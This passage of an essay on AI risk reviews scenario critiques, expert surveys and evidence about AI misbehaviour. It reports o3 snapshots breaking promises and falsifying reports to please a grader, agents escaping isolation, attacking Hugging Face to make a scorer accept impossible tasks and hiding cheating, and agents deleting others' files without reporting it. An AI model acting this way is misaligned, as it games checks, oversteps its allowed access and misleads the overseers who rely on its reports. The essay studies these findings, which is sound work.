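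Competition could narrow that gap. A company may make more money by giving its AI more authority than its rivals do, and a government may fear falling behind another country. dkalish points to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, in which the United States and China set up special economic zones without some of the rules that slow adoption. A system could also take access that nobody gave it. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat this as a security problem and defend against it as companies defend against human intruders, by limiting what each program can reach and monitoring what it does.

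Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their position in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which answers common misreadings and compares their thesis with *AI 2027*. In November 2025, they published an essay in the magazine *Asterisk* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and another of the scenario's authors. All five agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. They also agreed that AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it were developed and adopted soon. Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism therefore depends partly on their doubt that such AI will come soon.

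### Scenarios that rest on other scenarios

Floridi objects to the form of the argument. In *Should we be afraid of AI?*, he describes believers and disbelievers as rival churches, the "Singularitarians" and the "AItheists", and thinks both are mistaken. He says the believers go from "if superintelligence appeared, we would be in trouble" to being worried, without showing that superintelligence is more than conceivable. He remarks that we would be in even worse trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. His challenge was fair in 2016 but has less force now that AI systems are proving famous conjectures. It still applies to later steps in the argument, such as a machine overpowering everyone who opposes it.

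Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, makes a related point in a remark that Yampolskiy quotes. Doomsday scenarios consist of many if-then steps, and the failure of any one of them prevents the disaster. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the chance of the whole is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

Yampolskiy's answer is that there are many routes to a dangerous AI, including people who build one on purpose. If there were five independent routes, each with an 11% chance, the chance that at least one led to disaster would be

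1 − (1 − 0.11)⁵ ≈ 0.44

But the routes aren't independent, since most of them require a system that can defeat human resistance. If that is impossible, those routes all fail together. The right answer in this example is between 11% and 44%, depending on assumptions that nobody has measured.

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI to see how well academics support such scenarios. They found many bold claims with little evidence, including some that define dangerous AI by whether it is conscious. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, institutions or the power of large technology companies. They conclude that these futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible.

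Much of this criticism seems deserved, and Narayanan and Kapoor also point to the neglect of institutions. But Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases in September 2024, so their sample leaves out later work and most of the tests that companies and nonprofits publish themselves. Their conclusion is also about whole scenarios such as human extinction, which researchers can't test, though they can test whether training gives systems goals that nobody intended.

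### Testing what a model has learned to aim for

In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, ran such a test. In reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or whatever it predicts the grader will reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so watching them then doesn't reveal which kind a model is.

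The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed about its grader:

1. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. In these, the grader prefers one thing and somebody else, for example OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
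3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

If the copies behave differently, and each does what it believes the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The researchers began with choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. They applied the method to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from early to late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

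On average across 14 coding tests, the later snapshots sided with the grader more often than the earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and an invented European law, the later snapshots behaved much like the earlier ones. The change was therefore specific to the grader, so a better ability to absorb documents would not easily explain it on its own.

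To test the model on a choice that matters, the researchers next had it promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then gave it a task it could complete only by using that tool.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

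Percentages are hard to compare near 0% and 100%, so Højmark and colleagues used log-odds for the coding tests. The log-odds of a behaviour that occurs at rate R are ln(R / (1 − R)). In log-odds, the gap between the columns is about 0.75 for the early snapshot and about 4.2 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a report, showed the same pattern.

To check the method, the researchers also trained models to please a particular authority, then tested whether the method identified the right one. It usually did, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests.

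The study is good evidence that training can produce a goal its developers didn't choose, and that more of the same training can strengthen it. But the snapshots had no safety training, so they weren't the version of o3 that OpenAI sold. On two of the four main coding tests, the rise was smaller and the evidence was mixed. Breaking a promise to get a better grade makes a model untrustworthy, but it isn't an attempt to take over, and the study doesn't show a model gathering resources or resisting shutdown.

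Reward-seeking could make safety tests less reliable. A reward-seeking model that believes graders reward honesty will pass a test of honesty, but the researchers say it may behave differently when it isn't being graded. They found that one model snapshot chose what users wanted, explicitly because it expected graders to reward that choice.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The same month, a much larger case happened by accident. On July 8, OpenAI started running tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several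 days, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know about this at the time.

METR found that the agents seemed to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal the answers. They aimed to make it accept impossible tasks as solved. They also expected the scorer to check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company partly to get past that check, which OpenAI had never set up, as far as METR knows.

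This fits the argument from goals to harm quite well. Nobody gave the agents a drive to dominate, and access to another company's computers was useful to them only for getting a better score. It also answers Pinker's point about misunderstood orders, because agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. But some agents deliberately ended their own runs to get information for the others. An agent has reason to avoid shutdown only to the extent that continuing to run serves its goal, and here stopping sometimes served it better.

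People who know the case well disagree about how alarming it is. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls it a "major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last. An article from the University of Sydney instead blames "a gross failure of security governance" and says the models were optimising for the test they had been given. It warns against imagining that the systems have minds because they talk like us. Both readings can be true. The argument describes a system that pursues a score through any opening it finds, and such a system doesn't have to be conscious. But better security would probably have stopped these agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

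OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* identifies the model mainly responsible as an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release. This is awkward for those who expect the slow spread of products through society to limit the danger, because slow adoption gives no protection against a system that causes trouble before it becomes a product.

METR's three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and did not examine the company's safeguards. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary with the same title that the agents under investigation "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". Most of their attempts at concealment targeted the scorer.

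### How often agents cheat

A single incident can't show how common such behaviour is. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file another team was still using, and didn't report the deletion.

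| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. For Claude Opus 5.5, the range is 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private tests to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. Still, a spread from under 1% to over 60% is far too large to be noise, and suggests that cheating depends heavily on how a company trains its models. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5.

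Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) came to a similar conclusion from its own cybersecurity tests. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but more capable models didn't do so more often. This is evidence against any simple rule that more capable models behave worse. AISI is concerned that the same rate of cheating could do more damage as models get better at it. It accidentally gave one model an impossible task, and the model tried so persistently to reach the institute's own systems that it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

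A low rate can still mean many incidents when agents run in large numbers. At 0.8%, a million runs would include about 8,000 with cheating. A low score is also ambiguous if models can learn to behave well specifically for graders, as the o3 snapshots did.

Cheating can also spread from one agent to another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents had an empty shared record and knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated in the first round. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing one agent alone can therefore badly underestimate what a group will do. This spread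 may also help explain how hundreds of agents came to join the attack on Hugging Face.

### From a break-in to a loss of control

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in February, five months before the break-in. It found early signs of the abilities an AI would need to escape human control, but not at a level that would make escape possible. It also noted that experts disagree about how likely that is.

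The summer's events are a reason to reconsider that judgement, because they involved several of the abilities in question. The agents worked together for days without human direction, got into a real company's systems and tried to disguise their cheating. In February it would have been reasonable to doubt that AI systems would do all of this outside an experiment designed to provoke it.

That is still very far from a catastrophe. The agents' goal was a passing score on a test, a small goal that people could have satisfied or removed at any time. They were attacking a company that wasn't expecting them, whereas a system that tried to seize lasting power would face governments and security teams that knew about it and could cut off its computers. It would also have to survive being switched off. METR describes the attack winding down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12.

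## Surveys that ask researchers for dates and probabilities

Nobody can run a test to find out when machines will match people at everything, or how likely a catastrophe would be afterwards, so for more than a decade researchers have asked people who work on AI for their best guesses. Two results from a 2023 survey have spread widely: that AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047, and that they see a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction. Both leave out a lot of what the respondents said. Other answers in the same survey give 2116 instead of 2047.

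### Two early polls

For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) wanted to know how many experts shared a worry that others considered science fiction. In 2012 and 2013 they polled four groups: people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at conferences on artificial general intelligence (roughly, human-level AI), members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people they contacted, 170 replied.

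The survey asked about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent (the middle one when answers are ranked) gave it a 50% chance of existing by a date between 2040 and 2050, depending on the group surveyed, and a 90% chance by 2075. Respondents expected superintelligence to follow within 30 years and put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three.

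The groups differed much more about the danger than about the date. People from the general-intelligence conferences gave an average 24% chance of an existential catastrophe, while the most-cited authors gave 8%. The conference-goers supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so inviting fewer of them would have lowered the survey's overall estimate.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI in 2016, doubted that these groups represented the field. That year he asked 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), all of them established researchers, when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Of the 80 who answered, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years and 25% chose never. He published the results in MIT Technology Review under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think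 Superintelligent AI Is a Threat to Humanity".

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. A fellow who expected it in 30 years and feared it would have chosen "more than 25 years". This seems to refute the headline. The two polls also don't disagree much about timing, since Müller and Bostrom's respondents mostly expected human-level machines in the 2040s and superintelligence some time later. Etzioni's most useful finding is probably that a quarter of a distinguished group thought superintelligence would never arrive.

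### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. In 2023 the team wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in the previous year at any of six leading venues: five conferences, where most machine-learning research appears, and one journal. They contacted about 20,000 people, paid respondents $50 each, and received 2,778 responses between October 5 and 24. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2025, reports the 2022 and 2023 results together.

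They asked about human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", a much more demanding definition than the one Müller and Bostrom gave the same term. Full automation of labour exists when "for any occupation, machines could be built" to do it better and more cheaply than people. For both, they told respondents to consider what is feasible, not what is adopted, and to ignore work where being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as serving on a jury.

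| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation of labour by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

The HLMI date moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by thirteen years in the next fourteen months, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey added researchers who had published in four more venues, but their answers were similar to those of the other respondents, so adding them doesn't explain the change.

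Expected dates for narrower tasks changed much less. The surveys covered 32 such tasks in both years, including folding laundry and writing a good school essay, and the expected dates moved by an average of only one year. Eleven moved later. Close dates have less room to move, but the contrast suggests that the HLMI date partly reflects the general mood among researchers.

Few respondents expected a sudden leap after HLMI. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines vastly better than people at every profession would exist within two years of HLMI, and a 60% chance that they would exist within thirty. Respondents also judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct.

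### How thousands of guesses become one date

No respondent wrote "2047". Half of them named the number of years until they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. The other half gave its chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. The team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers. Call this curve Fᵢ(t), person *i*'s probability that HLMI exists by year *t*. With N respondents, the combined forecast is the average of the curves:

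F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

The year 2047 is where F(t) reaches 50%.

An average like this can describe a view that nobody holds. Suppose five people are certain that a milestone will arrive in 2040 and five are certain that it will arrive in 2150. For every year in between, the average probability that it has arrived is 50%, although none of them thinks the chance is 50%. If one person switched dates, the average would pass 50% in either 2040 or 2150, depending on which way they switched.

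Something close to this happened with full automation of labour. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and found that, for 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another near one. The date of 2116 therefore falls between the views of two opposing groups. Under the original method, the combined chance doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because some respondents gave such distant dates. Opinions on HLMI also varied widely but didn't split into two groups.

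Adamczewski tried several other methods. The team's curves have only two adjustable settings, so they can't always pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. More flexible curves fixed such cases but hardly changed the overall result. Taking the median probability for each year instead of the average changed the result more, though he has very little confidence that the median is the better choice.

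He also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations into a single forecast of a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The individual forecasts varied widely. A quarter gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. Charts of the 2023 results show a narrow band around the average, which a casual reader could mistake for agreement. The band shows only how precisely the team measured the average, and it narrowed in 2023 because more people answered.

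### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every occupation too. Full automation of labour should therefore be feasible no later than HLMI, but respondents put it 69 years later. The gap also appeared in earlier surveys, at 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

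Nor does it come from the averaging. It is already there in the median answers that Adamczewski took from the raw 2023 data:

| Question | HLMI (every task) | Full automation of labour (every occupation) |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

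Different random groups answered the two questions, 1,714 people for HLMI and 774 for labour, so individual respondents weren't contradicting themselves. But random groups of this size should hold similar opinions, so differences between the groups probably don't explain the fifteenfold gap between 2% and 30%.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason. One difference is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. But a fear of disruption would have to be enormous to explain the gap. If HLMI has a 50% chance within 40 years without disruption, and full automation has only a 10% chance within 50 years overall, then the chance of avoiding disruption can't be more than about

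10% / 50% = 20%

Respondents would have to think a major disruption of science was at least 80% likely, and it's hard to believe most of them did.

The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before giving a date for all labour, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and to name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. In an earlier version of the paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of jobs in science, with 77, so many of them expected work like their own to be among the last that machines could do.

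Respondents may also have misread the question. The earlier version suggests that some thought full automation required employers to adopt the machines, even though the wording excluded this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, makes the same mistake when it describes the labour question as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment". Researchers hurrying through a fifteen-minute survey could certainly make it too. The word "occupation" may also bring physical work to mind more readily than "task" does.

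This survey contained another clear example of what psychologists call a framing effect, a change in answers that comes from wording alone. Respondents who named a date for a 50% chance of HLMI put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave chances for fixed dates implied 34 years, even though both groups were given the same definition of the same milestone. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern, and nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate.

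Readers of the survey disagree about how to treat the 69-year gap. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, thinks researchers reasoned far more clearly about tasks, and that the labour date means little except in comparison with earlier answers to the same question. Adamczewski gives the two questions equal weight. Mowshowitz is right that the two dates can't both be literally correct, but that doesn't settle which one to discard. Researchers who had just considered surgeons and truck drivers may have noticed real obstacles that they overlooked when asked about "every task". The problem with Adamczewski's pooled date of 2073 is that it is a compromise between conflicting answers.

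Most people have quoted only the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at twenty articles that cite the survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. AI Impacts had warned against this in 2022, when it described the headline of its own announcement, which appears in *2022 ai expert survey results*, as "biasedly not including" the answers about labour.

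In a footnote to his analysis, Adamczewski mentions a stricter reading, on which expert opinion about the date is "undefined or unstable". That seems the best description of the evidence. A researcher who studies image recognition may have no fixed belief about when machines will do everything, and may make one up when surveyed. The answers do establish the weaker point that in 2023 very few AI researchers considered HLMI impossible within a lifetime, and very few were sure that it was near.

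### The chance of catastrophe

The team also asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and most of the pessimists gave at least 5% to an extremely good one. On average, respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 9% chance, down from 14% in 2022, although the median stayed at 5%.

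Each respondent then got one of three questions about extinction, which the team worded differently on purpose.

| Outcome | Median chance | Respondents giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad in the long run, supposing HLMI exists | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| The same, because people can't control AI | 10% | 51% |

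The last row shows another framing effect. Extinction through losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, which includes it. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to picture, and people tend to find a detailed story more likely than a more general one that includes it.

The figures also include "disempowerment", which covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. Some respondents mentioned such outcomes in their comments. The answers therefore don't support a headline that gives AI a 5% chance of killing everyone. The 5% is also the middle answer, and the average for the general extinction question in the second row was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high numbers.

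Respondents rated how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait whose median rating fell below an even chance. Even so, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority than it had, up from 49% in 2016.

Other surveys found a similar mixture of optimism and concern, though their estimates differed. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, the median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 2%. In a 2022 survey of 327 computational linguistics researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

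*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard University event on the subject, taken before it began. Their average answer to an adapted version of the general extinction question was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. The wording and answer format differed slightly, and AI had advanced a lot in the two years between the surveys. But much of the gap probably arose because people worried about AI are more likely to attend an event about its dangers. If worried researchers were also more likely to answer the AI Impacts survey, its results would be misleading too.

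### Dietterich's refusal

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was one of 20,000 people invited to take the 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes his complaint that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, some told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to such a question could be used to support an alarming conclusion.

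This is a fair criticism of the question about five outcomes, which does contain that assumption. But the three extinction questions don't, and the people who answered them were more likely to give at least a 10% chance, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the results. Asking about extinction at all may also make it seem like a serious possibility. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it, because the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen. But answers were higher for the question that did name a cause, which suggests that more detail might not have made people less worried.

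Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, also ignored her invitation, because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior people, who get less email, were more likely to reply. That would matter little for the main result, since Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the chance people gave to an extremely bad outcome. She also objected that the organisers had left out the conferences on AI ethics, which does limit whom the survey represents.

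Some critics also pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and often treats AI as a threat to human survival. The funding is a reason to read the survey questions carefully, which anyone can do because the team publishes them.

### Who didn't answer

Grace answered the critics at length in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her most important replies concern the response rate of about 15%, which she argues is normal or even high for such a large survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A University College London survey of AI researchers got 4%.

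A normal response rate can still leave room for a large error. Non-response bias arises when those who answer differ from those who don't. In 2023, 47% of the people who answered the general extinction question gave at least a 10% chance. If every non-respondent would have given less, the true share would be only

0.15 × 47% ≈ 7%

If every non-respondent would have given at least 10%, the share of researchers giving at least 10% would be 92%. Neither extreme is realistic, but we can't rule them out from the response rate alone, so we need evidence about the people who didn't respond.

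Grace's invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risks, so most people had little reason to accept or refuse because of their views on extinction. Of those who answered any question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but extinction didn't come up until the third page. In 2022 Grace also sent invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for warning about AI. The logos made no clear difference to who replied.

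For 2023 the team also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average person to take part, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. But only about one in ten of the researchers were women, so this can't have changed the results much. People with a first degree from Asia were 84% as likely to take part. Those who did expected HLMI sooner and gave higher chances of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate made the results slightly less alarming.

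Her best test of whether worried enthusiasts produced the 5% figure uses a survey question on how much respondents had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% said "a great deal". Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to fill in a survey to promote it, so enthusiasts probably didn't produce the result.

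This test can't detect the opposite problem, which is sceptics like Dietterich who stay away on purpose. A tiny informal poll suggested that such motives could account for about 10% of non-respondents. Grace considers this unlikely and thinks it would have little effect on the results anyway, but a rough calculation shows why the exact share matters. In the question about five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Suppose that 10% of the non-respondents were sceptics who would all have given less than 5%, and that everyone else resembled the respondents. The sceptics would be 8.5% of everyone invited, and the share giving at least 5% would be

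0.915 × 58% ≈ 53%

That is still a majority. But if sceptics made up a little over 16% of the non-respondents, the share would drop below half and the median below 5%.

The poll was part of the 2024 survey, which gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only twelve used it, and two of them mentioned wanting to prevent the consequences of such research, one because it might help campaigns to slow AI down. Twelve people are far too few to show how common this motive was among those who declined, so the median of 5% could be somewhat too high. Only a much larger bias would overturn the broader finding that a large minority of AI researchers take the risk seriously.

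### Experts in AI, not in forecasting

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents carried out a careful risk analysis, and the survey didn't ask them to justify their numbers. This objection would apply even if everyone had replied. He would rather pay researchers to assess each risk and benefit properly.

Grace largely agrees that the forecasts are unreliable. She points out that the answers vary so widely that most respondents must be quite wrong. She still defends the survey because it disproves the claim, which people used to make, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and she thinks the guesses of thousands of informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge.

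Her first point is stronger because it treats the survey as evidence of what researchers believe, which is what surveys measure. The second depends on whether researchers' guesses contain any information about the future. Knowing how to train a neural network may help someone predict next year's models, but it is much less obvious that it helps them predict how governments, companies and machines will interact decades from now.

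People are also bad at expressing small probabilities. Someone who considers a disaster extremely unlikely might write 1% or 5% when one in a million is closer to what they mean. In one experiment, researchers gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, before asking for an answer in the form "1 in X". The resulting extinction probabilities were nearly a million times lower than with the usual question. Grace replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, and that someone who means one in a million is more likely to round to 0% or 1% than to 5%. She adds that if the high numbers were just slips, careful thought should lower them, yet respondents who had thought a lot about advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher numbers than the rest. The reply about rounding is convincing for the many people who wrote 10% or more, but less so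 for those who wrote 5%, which may have been a polite way of saying "unlikely".

### Answers from 2023

The 2023 respondents answered before the first reasoning models and the progress of 2025 and 2026, so their 2047 estimate for HLMI is not a reliable guide to what AI researchers think today. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems, within 27 years, or by about 2050. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution less than three years after the survey, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. HLMI may not be as far ahead of schedule, because machines have improved much faster at mathematics than at housework.

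AI Impacts has since published its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The subtitle, "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", indicates that researchers' expected dates moved earlier again. But those answers are also about two years old, and AI Impacts lists no later survey.

Opinions about the pace of AI may have changed too. In 2023, 35% of respondents said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The questions differ, so we can't tell from these results how many people changed their minds.

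## What researchers worry about, and what they sign

In forecasting surveys, people put numbers on events that many of them have hardly thought about. Saying what worries them is easier. In the largest survey to ask about this, a team at University College London (UCL) asked thousands of AI researchers in the summer of 2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only about 3% named existential risk, which seems at first to contradict the forecasts.

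### The one thing that worries researchers most

People could answer in their own words, and 3,718 did. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, putting some answers in two or three, and found that no single worry dominated.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
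| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety, unspecified | 1.6% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

The size of a category depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Fears of losing control of AI could fall in any of the last five rows, which together make up 12%, more than malicious use. That figure is an upper limit, because it counts some answers twice and includes some worries about controlling today's systems. The team also divided worries about misuse finely, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one kind of bad or careless use. On any reasonable count, researchers worried more about what people would do with AI than about what AI would do by itself.

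In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, called the results "a clear corrective to the media hype". Karanam also acknowledged that the 3% figure is incomplete, since a larger group worried about controlling future systems.

### A top worry is not a probability

In the AI Impacts survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of disaster, depending on the question. Both results can be right, because a researcher might see a 10% chance of catastrophe some decades from now and still worry more about the fake videos already in circulation. Similarly, many drivers would say that traffic or the price of petrol worries them most, although they know a crash could kill them and they wear a seat belt. If 40 researchers in 100 give at least a 10% chance of disaster, and one in twelve of those 40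 considers it the biggest worry, then about 3% of all the researchers would name it.

O'Donovan and colleagues infer from the answers that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and not as a potential superintelligence. That inference goes too far, because the question was about researchers' main worry, not about what they think machines will be able to do. In the same survey, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable and 24% disagreed, though the survey didn't define the term. Among those who thought it inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. So even most researchers who expect AGI worry more about something else.

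The answers don't measure how worried people are, either. When asked to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, 87% said the benefits were greater or the two balanced, and 9% said the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with only 21% of the public.

The UCL team objects that forecasting surveys treat researchers as if they had special access to the future, and hide how uncertain and divided they are. An open question has the advantage of not suggesting extinction to respondents, but it records only one worry per person. If every researcher had ranked extinction as their second-biggest worry about AI, the survey would have reported 0%.

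### Do the unworried know the arguments?

Some researchers may be unworried because they have considered the arguments for danger and rejected them, and others because they have never heard those arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 people, about two-thirds of them academic AI researchers, how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and from ordinary machine learning.

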